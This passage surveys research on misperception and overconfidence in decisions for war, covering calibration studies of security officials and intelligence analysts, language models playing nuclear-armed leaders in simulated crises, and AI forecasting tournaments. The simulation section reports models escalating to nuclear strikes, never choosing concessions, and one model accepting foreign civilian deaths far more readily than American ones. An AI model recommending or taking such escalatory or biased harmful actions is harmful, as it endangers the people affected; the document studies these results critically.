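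*Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), by Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, measures false beliefs more directly, because surveys can show what the public thinks. Between 2004 and 2024, American foreign-policy elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. They seem to have relied on a stereotype of ordinary Americans. An official who makes this mistake could wrongly doubt that voters would support an ally, and so fail to warn off an attacker. This doesn't prove that the same officials misjudge foreign governments as badly, but they have far more opportunities to learn about their own voters.

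### From a bias to a war

The size of an effect in an experiment may be a poor guide to its size in a crisis. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, found that presenting a situation as hypothetical made little difference, but adding detail about the context weakened the effects. A president has far more detail than a survey respondent, so the wording of one briefing might matter less, though it might matter more if he is exhausted and has an hour to decide.

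Even if an experiment measured the effect of a bias perfectly, it wouldn't show which decisions the bias had changed. Suppose 40 of every 100 leaders would choose force if they thought they had something to gain, and 60 would if they thought they were facing a loss. Suppose also that thinking about losses never makes anyone less willing to fight. Then 20 of the 60 leaders who choose force when facing a loss, or a third, do so because of the bias. The other 40 would have done so anyway, and the experiment can't show which group a particular leader belongs to.

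The experiments don't show how often a choice of force leads to war, since the other side may give way, or how often real leaders face the conditions the researchers created. Renshon helped draw up the original list of hawkish biases, yet he told Harvard Magazine that he and Kahneman didn't think cognitive biases were the main explanation for decisions to go to war. To show that a bias was decisive in a government's choice to go to war, a historian would need evidence from that government, such as minutes in which a leader changed his mind after an adviser described the same odds in terms of lives saved.

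## Tests of how well security officials judge uncertainty

Researchers can test whether people are overconfident by asking them about the real world and checking their answers, which Johnson could not do with imaginary crises. With thousands of answers, they can measure calibration, which is how closely the probabilities people assign to statements match how often those statements prove true.

### Scoring a probability

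A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If 57 percent of the statements in a quiz are true, someone who answers "57 percent" to all of them is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the true statements from the false ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to make that distinction. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better.

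Someone who says 90 percent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the statement is true and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is false. If only 57 percent of the statements she rates this way are true, her average score is

0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 ≈ 0.354.

If she had said 60 percent each time, she would have averaged 0.246. A person who always says 50 percent, expressing no view either way, scores 0.250 whatever the truth is, so even that would have earned her a better score than her actual answers did.

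An estimate of 50 percent is little help to decision-makers. In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) examined 105 assessments by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces. The 50–50 assessments were less rigorous than the successful predictions, which suggests that some trainees used them to avoid the question.

### Friedman's survey

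The figures of 90 and 57 percent come from the largest public collection of probability judgments by security officials. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were studying at four military colleges in North America and Europe between 2015 and 2023. Nearly three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes over 90 percent of students took part, so the results don't depend on a few keen volunteers.

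Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each was true. Most were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that officials rated 90 percent likely to be true were true 57 percent of the time (the article's introduction gives 58 percent), and those they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. Even when officials were completely certain, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. A completely certain answer scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, so the average score for these answers was also worse than 0.250.

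The officials' mean Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them scored worse than they would have by answering 50 percent every time. They did know something, since 57 percent of the statements they rated at 90 percent were true, compared with 32 percent of those they rated at 10 percent. If they had answered 57 and 32 percent instead, they would have scored about 0.245 and 0.218 on those statements. Friedman calculated that 96 percent of participants would have improved their scores by making every judgment less certain.

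Officials rarely use percentages at work, so Friedman had some of them choose from a list of phrases instead. They were still overconfident. Thirty-two percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. All nineteen classes showed the same bias, as did both soldiers and civilians.

The officials Friedman surveyed did much worse than volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people to make nearly a million forecasts about world politics. Events that the volunteers called 95 percent likely happened about 85 percent of the time, while statements that the officials called 95 percent likely to be true were true 62 percent of the time. The volunteers could follow the news and revise their forecasts, whereas Friedman told the officials not to look anything up, so the gap doesn't show that amateurs judge better than professionals. A fairer comparison is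 with 775 people recruited online who took the same survey as one class of officials. They were about as overconfident as the officials, which suggests that a career in security does little to improve this kind of judgment.

It also suggests that the choice of questions may explain some of the overconfidence. People tend to be more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, and someone who writes a quiz may prefer facts that will surprise people. An official whose intuitions are usually sound would do badly on such a quiz. Friedman used more than 250 questions and found overconfidence in almost any subset of them, so a few trick questions can't be responsible. But if the questions as a whole were harder than the ones officials normally face, every subset would exaggerate their overconfidence.

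### A tendency to answer yes

The officials were further off when they thought a statement was probably true than when they thought it was probably false. Their estimates of 90 percent were off by 33 percentage points, and their estimates of 10 percent were off by 22. Friedman suspected that they were prone to false positives, meaning that they too readily believed false statements. But the wording of the questions could have produced the same pattern, so he ran an experiment.

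He randomly gave officials one of two opposite versions of each question. For one question, some estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 questions, the sum averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent for 244 of them.

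Friedman offers two explanations. People may find it easier to imagine how something could be true than how it could be false, or they may tend to agree with statements they are given. He recommends that analysts compare several possibilities instead of judging only one. In 2002, for example, they could have asked whether Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, rockets or something else.

He also suggests that this bias may contribute to exaggerated threats and to mutual optimism. An official considering whether a rival will attack may overrate the danger, and generals on both sides may overrate their chances when considering whether their own plans will work. But the same official might overrate the chance of peace if asked whether the rival would hold back. The bias therefore favours hawks only if governments usually ask about attacks and victories, as they probably do.

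The bias is also fairly small. Suppose it made two governments' estimates of their own chances of victory add up to 110 percent. In the earlier example, where each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, a settlement became impossible only when the estimates added up to more than 120 percent. The tendency to say yes would therefore halve the bargaining range, but it would not cause a war without some other source of optimism.

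### Two minutes of training

Friedman also tested a way to reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, he showed a randomly selected group of officials how overconfident earlier classes had been and told them that almost everyone would have scored better with less certainty. They spent an average of two minutes reading this. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who hadn't seen it.

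The improvement of 0.017 is impressive for two minutes' work and too large to be plausibly due to chance. But the officials who read the warning still scored worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50 percent to every question. The warning closed only about two-fifths of the gap between the other officials' score and that very low standard.

About 91 percent of the improvement came from greater caution. The officials' average answer was 23 percentage points away from 50 percent, down from 28. There is no evidence that they became much better at telling true statements from false ones. Friedman couldn't test whether the effect lasted, because each official took only one survey.

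A longer course produced a similar change in intelligence analysts. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course that usually takes three to four hours. In one task, the analysts gave a range that was supposed to have a 90 percent chance of containing a city's population. Their ranges were too narrow at first, and the course helped correct this. In the other task, they judged whether statements comparing two cities were true. They were underconfident before the course and became more so afterwards. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had lowered the analysts' confidence without making them better at knowing when they were right.

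General advice to be less certain can therefore do harm. Friedman tells officials to treat a likely outcome as closer to 60 percent than 90 percent. If an analyst's 90 percent judgments prove right 90 percent of the time, following his advice and saying 60 percent instead would worsen her average score from 0.09 to 0.18. Officials need to know their own records before they adjust their judgments, and few know them. Friedman reports that American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such data, on the grounds that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

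### Forecasts in real intelligence reports

Some intelligence analysts seem to be too cautious. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011, mostly about the Middle East and Africa. The analysts gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts in internal versions of their reports. For example, they gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

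The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and their mean Brier score was 0.074. Giving the events' overall frequency as the forecast every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, which was greater for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct most of it by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75 percent to 90 percent, whereas Friedman advises making them less extreme.

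Part of the explanation may be that the analysts chose what to forecast. The CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* warns that a tally of correct judgments means little if it includes trivial ones, such as the prediction that Soviet leaders would keep distrusting the United States. Easy questions also leave little room for overconfidence. If 94 percent of an analyst's forecasts are right, she will overstate her accuracy by only 6 percentage points even if she is completely certain of every one. Mandel and Barnes made a similar point in the magazine Policy Options.

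They had also left out forecasts too vague to score, but the analysts' results remained good when they made rough allowances for these. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), they scored 2,013 forecasts and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. The analysts did as well on key judgments, the main conclusions of their reports, as on other forecasts. Trivial forecasts are therefore less likely to explain their success, though important judgments can also be easy.

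American estimates of which countries wanted nuclear weapons became much more accurate in the 1960s. The political scientist Nicholas Miller compared nearly 200 judgments from 1957 to 1966 with what the countries did. According to his online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2022), 6 of the 14 statements from 1957 and 1958 that he coded as certain proved true, compared with 29 of 31 from 1960 to 1966. Most of the early errors were false positives. In the 1950s, the estimates wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to Canada, Sweden, Japan and several other countries at least twice each.

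Miller argues that the analysts learned from these failures. He considers other explanations for the improvement in their estimates, including new spy satellites and President Kennedy's greater interest in the problem. The satellites, however, mostly watched countries other than those where the estimates improved, and accuracy had already risen by 1960, before Kennedy took office. But repeated judgments about the same few countries are not independent, so the improvement may reflect a single broad lesson, that most countries able to build a bomb would not try.

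Sherman Kent's office produced both these estimates and the mistaken one about Cuba in September 1962. By Miller's figures, more than 80 percent of its testable judgments about nuclear intentions in 1961 and 1963 were right. The office was therefore doing well on a related problem, though this did not prevent an error on Cuba, the judgment that mattered most. Its record fits Kent's defence better than the idea that its analysts were generally incompetent.

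Friedman cites a third study of real reports, in which Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found American analysts overconfident in some areas, underconfident in others and poorly calibrated overall. Because the reports used words rather than numbers, experienced analysts read them and inferred a probability for each of 99 possible events. Of the 24 events that these readers gave roughly a 70 percent chance, only 8 happened, which looks like overconfidence. Only 1 of the 29 events they gave roughly a 30 percent chance happened, which looks like underconfidence. But the inferred probabilities were too high in both groups, so this mixed result fits Friedman's finding about false positives quite well.

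But the readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On about a quarter of the questions that more than one person read, the probabilities they inferred differed by at least 50 percentage points. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, pointed out that the inferred probabilities were strongly correlated with the readers' own forecasts. The original study may have measured the readers' opinions as much as the reports' conclusions.

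### From quick judgments to decisions for war

Unlike Friedman's officials, the Canadian analysts knew their regions, had time to think, and had to defend their forecasts to managers. Friedman accepts that such procedures may reduce overconfidence or even overcorrect for it. His survey measures what officials believe before anyone has challenged them, so it can't show that a government's considered estimate of a war will be overconfident.

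Friedman argues that these first impressions matter anyway because people tend to revise them too little, discussion doesn't reliably remove biases, and crises leave little time for analysis. Senior officials also often skip the procedures that their analysts have to follow. His example is the Bush administration, which relied on its intuitions about the occupation of Iraq. This last point is the strongest reason to take the survey seriously, because leaders, not analysts, decide whether to go to war. But nobody has collected enough numerical forecasts from leaders to score them in the same way.

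Leaders can also misunderstand a careful estimate when it is expressed in words rather than numbers. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. *Value of Precision* (2017), by Friedman and his co-authors, recounts that the Chiefs put the plan's chance of success at about 30 percent but told Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report had meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. Writing down the number might have prevented this misunderstanding, whereas better calibration would not have.

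Even if leaders were as overconfident as the officials Friedman surveyed, they would not necessarily start more wars. His survey measures excessive certainty, not excessive optimism. A leader who is too sure that an attack will fail is also overconfident, but she will stay at peace.

Suppose, for illustration, that the survey's error rates applied to forecasts of victory. Leaders who put their chance of winning at 90 percent would really have a 57 percent chance, and leaders who put it at 10 percent would really have a 32 percent chance. If peace is tolerable and a war is worth starting only when the chance of winning is above 70 percent, the optimistic leaders will attack when they should not. If peace is so bad that any chance above 30 percent justifies a war, the optimists will be right to attack, but the pessimists will stay at peace when fighting would have served them slightly better.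 In this example, excessive certainty causes wars when leaders have a good alternative to fighting and prevents them when leaders are desperate.

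## How AI models read adversaries in simulated crises

An official who knows that people in her position are usually overconfident might ask an AI system for a second opinion, probably a large language model, which learns to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing. A model has no career to protect and doesn't tire during a crisis. But frightened, proud or badly informed people wrote some of the text it learned from, so it may have learned their errors along with their knowledge. Researchers have looked for these errors by having models play the leaders of rival states.

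Two studies from 2024 began this work. Juan-Pablo Rivera and his colleagues had models run eight invented countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing among 27 actions ranging from negotiating to starting a conflict. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that none of these models de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Max Lamparth and his colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed. But a model can choose force without misreading its rival, so a test for misperception also has to record what the model expected the rival to do.

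### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026) recorded those expectations in *AI Arms and Influence*. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear-armed states that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, its rival's credibility and its own ability to forecast, and then predicted the rival's next move. It then declared an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the declared one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from descriptions of 30 actions. Payne gave each action a number that the models couldn't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. A formal protest counted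 as 3, a full-scale conventional assault as 80 and a first tactical nuclear strike as 450. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright.

### How far off the forecasts were

| Model | Mean absolute error | Overall bias | Average error when too low | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 172 | 66% | 6% |
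| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 135 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 179 | 51% | 8% |

The mean absolute error is the average distance between a forecast and the rival's action, regardless of direction. The overall bias averages the same differences but counts their direction, so a positive value means the rival was more aggressive on average than the model predicted. A model that predicted 100 twice and then saw actions of 0 and 200 would have a mean absolute error of 100 and a bias of zero.

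Gemini exaggerated its rivals' aggression, as Levy and Jervis think leaders usually do. GPT-5.2 underestimated it, and Claude showed little bias in either direction. If all three models had learned the same bias from human writing, their errors should be more alike.

Payne also reports an "optimism bias" for each model, in the fourth column of the table. He averaged the errors only from forecasts that were too low, so the figure measures how badly a model missed when its rival went further than it had expected, and it is always positive. A forecaster who was 100 points too high half the time and 100 points too low the other half would have no overall bias but would score 100 for optimism. The ranking is also misleading, because Gemini scores highest although it overestimated its rivals overall, and GPT-5.2 scores lowest although it was the only model that underestimated them overall.

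The scale distorts the averages because errors about nuclear moves dominate them. The single step from a nuclear threat to a tactical nuclear strike is 100 points, more than the 97 points between a formal protest and all-out conventional war. Suppose a model expected large military exercises (40) and its rival launched a full-scale ground assault (80). The forecast would count as exact in Payne's table because it was within 50 points, even though mistaking an invasion for an exercise would be a serious error.

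It is also hard to tell whether an error of 85 is good, because no people played the games and Payne didn't compare the models with a simple rule, such as expecting the rival to repeat its last move. The models' tasks weren't equally hard either. Ten of Gemini's 14 games had a deadline, compared with six of Claude's, and deadlines changed how some rivals behaved. But Claude and GPT-5.2 each had to predict Gemini, the least consistent player, in six games, while Gemini faced itself only once.

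### Rivals that changed under a deadline

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. The median of its most extreme actions rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) in open-ended games to 900 (between threatening the enemy's cities and preparing to strike them) in games with a deadline.

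GPT-5.2's rivals had seen it hold back and expected it to continue. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to outright victory and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude noted that desperation might change this but predicted only a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won. In a 20-turn game, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's threats as a bluff and predicted all-out conventional war. GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, and one of the simulation's random accidents turned it into an attack on cities. Payne's footnotes treat the attack on cities as GPT-5.2's choice, which exaggerates Gemini's error, although the forecast would have been badly wrong even without the accident.

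These mistakes resemble the American estimate of September 1962, which relied on the Soviet Union's record of caution. It was reasonable to expect a restrained rival to stay restrained early in a game, but less so as the deadline approached. If nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round, both sides have a reason to betray then, and if both expect this, they have a reason to do it a round earlier. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that cooperation in a repeated security dilemma broke down in every model tested when the game had a known end.

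Claude and Gemini therefore had the information they needed, but seem to have given more weight to their rival's character than to its circumstances, as people do when they make the fundamental attribution error. The evidence is a few striking games out of 21. Payne's text gives the same average errors for open-ended games as his table does for all games, so we can't tell how much worse the models' forecasts became under a deadline.

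### Accidents that looked deliberate

When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more extreme. Only that model learned that the change was an accident. No model ever told its rival, and the rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this misreading a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error.

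It may have been a sensible inference. Suppose that accidents happen 10 percent of the time, and that in the remaining turns the rival deliberately goes beyond its declared intention 60 percent of the time, which is roughly what Claude did at high levels of escalation. When such a rival exceeds its declaration, the probability that it was an accident is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.16,

so a model that assumes intent will be right about five times in six. If the rival deliberately exceeds its declarations only 10 percent of the time, the probability rises to 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53 percent. A model that never considered an accident with such a rival would be making a real error. In Payne's main example GPT-5.2 was judging Claude, so its suspicion was probably justified.

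A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objected that the accidents could only make actions more extreme, and that they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the study. They may also have affected the forecast errors. If each of the 46 accidents in about 650 moves added 200 points, and Payne scored forecasts against the resulting action, accidents would shift the average bias by about 14 points towards underestimation. This shift is too small to explain GPT-5.2's figure of +43, but it would mean that Claude slightly overestimated how extreme its rivals' intended actions were.

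### Seeing the spiral and escalating anyway

One scenario came close to testing worst-case inference directly. Each player received a warning that the other was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Because both received it, the warning was false for both at the start. Claude noted significant gaps in its intelligence, opened by returning its forces to their original positions, and eventually won. Gemini, playing GPT-5.2, ordered an all-out nuclear attack on turn 4. By then GPT-5.2 had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row while escalating its use of nuclear weapons, so Gemini had evidence of a threat beyond the false report.

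Later in its own game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated. But when it played a copy of itself in a different scenario, it recognised a dangerous spiral and ordered tactical nuclear strikes anyway. It argued that backing down would teach every rival that pressure worked. This is close to what Van Evera calls a tragedy, a spiral that a government enters knowingly.

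But Claude may have taken its argument from the instructions. Payne had warned the declining power in the scenario that backing down would set off challenges around the world, and had described each rival as hostile. He presents GPT-5.2's view of Gemini as an insight that emerged from play, but GPT-5.2's phrase "dangerously high risk tolerance" closely follows the intelligence briefing he wrote. The models kept their distinctive styles when they switched sides, so the briefings don't explain how the models differed, but could explain what they had in common.

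Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The furthest they backed down was to their pre-crisis positions, in about 7 percent of moves. Payne finds this somewhat alarming, and it would be in a real adviser. But his rules rewarded the more extreme action, and whatever one side gained the other lost, so there was no bargaining range. As with the volunteers in Johnson's diamond game, we can't tell whether the models had a hawkish bias or were just trying to win.

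### Answers to single questions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested more models on far more questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. The researchers varied which country was deciding and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

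In the escalation scenarios, the models could avoid escalating, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23 percent. Both are Chinese models. Across all models, nearly all the nuclear choices were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2 percent or more of its answers.

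That looks very different from Payne's tournament, in which 95 percent of games included an action at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike. Part of the difference comes from counting games rather than moves. According to the LessWrong post, such actions made up at most 11 percent of any model's moves. An average game had about 31 moves across both sides. If each move independently had a 10 percent chance of reaching that level, about 96 percent of games (1 − 0.9³¹) would include at least one such move. There is still a gap between 10 percent and 2 percent. Payne's scoring could account for some of it, because it rewarded going further than a rival, which a single question does not.

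The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43 percent of the time, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 percent of the escalation prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once wouldn't know that another run might have given the opposite advice. The researchers deliberately introduced some of this variation by shuffling the options each time and using a setting that makes the output partly random. An official could reduce the problem by asking several times, but consistent advice isn't necessarily good advice. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

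Telling models that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a possible strategic nuclear strike increased the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. The increase may not be an error, because a threat to a country's survival may be a good reason to take more risk. The benchmark has no correct answers, and Jensen and colleagues didn't ask human experts the same questions. The benchmark measures what models recommend, so it can't show whether they misread a rival.

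### When only the name of the country changes

Across all eight models, 31 percent of answers were nuclear when North Korea was deciding and 10 percent when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues caution that the difference may not be bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines. In a smaller check, for example, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

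Doctrine is a less convincing explanation for a result from a newer model. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as a country's leader, whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of that country's civilians. The strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. The model struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese or Iranian, in 21 when they came from an invented country, and in none when they were American. When it led the United States, it struck China in 10 of 12 runs, but when it led China, it never struck the United States.

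This was an informal test of one scenario, published on a personal website, and Fitoussi found no such pattern in Claude Opus 5.5. The differences are still far too large to be chance. They have more to do with whose deaths the model will accept than with what it expects a rival to do, but a model like this would advise Washington to strike and Beijing to show restraint in the same situation. According to the benchmark paper, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

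### Where the behaviour comes from

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for why models escalate. Public writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to end a nuclear crisis or live with a defeat. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model that learned from this public record could come to expect too much aggression from everyone. Gemini did expect too much aggression, but GPT-5.2 expected too little, so the training text can't be the whole explanation.

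Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, but he admits that an outsider can't prove it. League and Dawson, who ran a wargame with AI players over a border dispute in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), also regard the source of the escalation as unknown. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 study of 12 models found that stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices in its simulations.

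The training text also weakens Payne's claim that his games support Jervis's theory of misperception. Strategists have written about spirals and security dilemmas for decades, and models have almost certainly learned from that work. When Claude describes a security dilemma, it may be repeating the theory, and it could even act as the theory predicts whether or not real leaders do. Panda and Reddie conclude that such games provide data about language models, not people.

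Someone choosing an AI adviser needs data about models, but Payne's models weren't advising anyone. He told them to play leaders, one firm and anxious about its image, the other unpredictable and ambitious. He also asked them to reflect on their own abilities every turn, which partly explains why Claude warned that it might be overconfident. It still threatened the enemy's cities that same turn. A minister who asks what a neighbour's troop movements mean might get a calmer answer, or one with no warning about overconfidence. A fairer test would have models and officials forecast the same real disputes before anyone knew the outcomes, then score both.

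## Trials of AI and other aids to human judgment

Forecasting tournaments come close to that fairer test because they score people and AI systems on the same real events. But an accurate forecast can prevent a war only if it improves a leader's judgment and the leader acts on it, and there is much less evidence on whether either happens. None of the trials below followed a leader through a real crisis. The closest involved forecasting geopolitical events, telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, or completing an exercise for intelligence analysts. The others used easier or safer subjects, such as share prices, medical scans and personal quarrels, so applying their results to a crisis is extrapolation.

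### How well AI systems forecast

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth. Metaculus is a website where people forecast public events, and hundreds of entrants had answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, had built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

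The Cup isn't a strict test, because the world's best forecasters may not enter it. It also gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which may favour a machine that can revise its forecasts every day.

Metaculus runs a more careful comparison alongside it. A team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answers some of the questions in a tournament for bots. The bots can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts and compares them with the combined forecasts of the ten bots that did best on the other questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. On a yes-or-no question, the score would be about −20 if, for example, the Pros gave 73 percent to what happened and the bots gave it 60 percent.

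| Season | Bot team's average score | 95 percent confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The summer result comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The range in the last row is estimated from the p-value he reports, 0.935. The bots had almost certainly improved a great deal since 2025, but the summer data can't show which team was better. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

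Even a tie wouldn't show that AI systems match the best people on war and diplomacy, because geopolitics was only one of 17 subjects in the spring tournament. Metaculus published separate scores by type of question. In the spring, the bots did better than the Pros on numerical questions (+3.5) and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.5), the form a question about an attack would usually take. These samples were too small to support firm conclusions.

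The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, made a stronger claim in July 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier tournaments. One system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. But the institute had last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate how they would have done on later questions.

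Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in 2024 had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although research shows that they do better in teams. It also objected that some of the "market" questions were matters of record, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July ever. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its complaints are fair.

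ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for some questions, which they can copy. Forecasts by one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and, after allowing for the number of tests, found none that had reliably beaten the price it was given. The superforecasters hadn't either, so this doesn't show that they were better than the AI systems. But a good score on these questions may owe a lot to other people's judgment, and a cabinet deciding whether a neighbour's secret mobilisation is a bluff would have no market to consult.

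Some researchers have claimed parity with human forecasters by having models "forecast" events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, questions these results because a model may have learned the outcome in training or found it in a search, and models can't reliably ignore what they have learned. This rules out the most convenient test for students of war, which would be to ask a model to forecast the events of July 1914.

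### Forecasting the effects of a decision

Tournament questions are mostly about what will happen, whereas a leader needs to know what will happen if she does or doesn't mobilise. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions of this kind around late 2025, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the top superforecasters.

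A correct answer to a conditional question can still mislead. Suppose that 50 of 100 crises are severe and lead to war half the time, and the other 50 are mild and lead to war a tenth of the time. Mobilising has no effect on either rate, but governments mobilise in 40 of the severe crises and only 10 of the mild ones. War then follows 21 of the 50 mobilisations (42 percent) and 9 of the 50 crises without mobilisation (18 percent). A leader given these figures by an accurate forecaster could wrongly conclude that mobilising more than doubles the risk of war.

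The remedy is to compare crises of equal severity, which is hard because nobody records severity in advance. An AI system can work through far more combinations of circumstances than a person can. At least one company is trying this, but no study has shown how well it works. The institute is testing the idea in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can do what they can't do with a real crisis: reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

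AI systems also have little track record on questions that take years to resolve, such as whether Russia would become as strong as Germany feared. Forecasting new technology may be harder still. Astral Codex Ten notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year, though some experts see this as a single large error that affected many related questions.

### Whether people judge better with help

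Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) ran the largest trial of AI assistance discussed here, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023 they randomly assigned people recruited online to one of three chatbots, and they analysed the answers of 991. Two of the chatbots were GPT-4-Turbo, one instructed to reason like a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened before. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to make forecasts. Everyone predicted six numbers for the end of December, including the level of an American share index and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea.

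People with the good assistant made errors 24 percent smaller on average than the control group's. People with the deliberately bad one did just as well, with errors 28 percent smaller. This is odd, because the bad assistant's own forecasts were very inaccurate, including a figure for migrants that was nearly six times too high.

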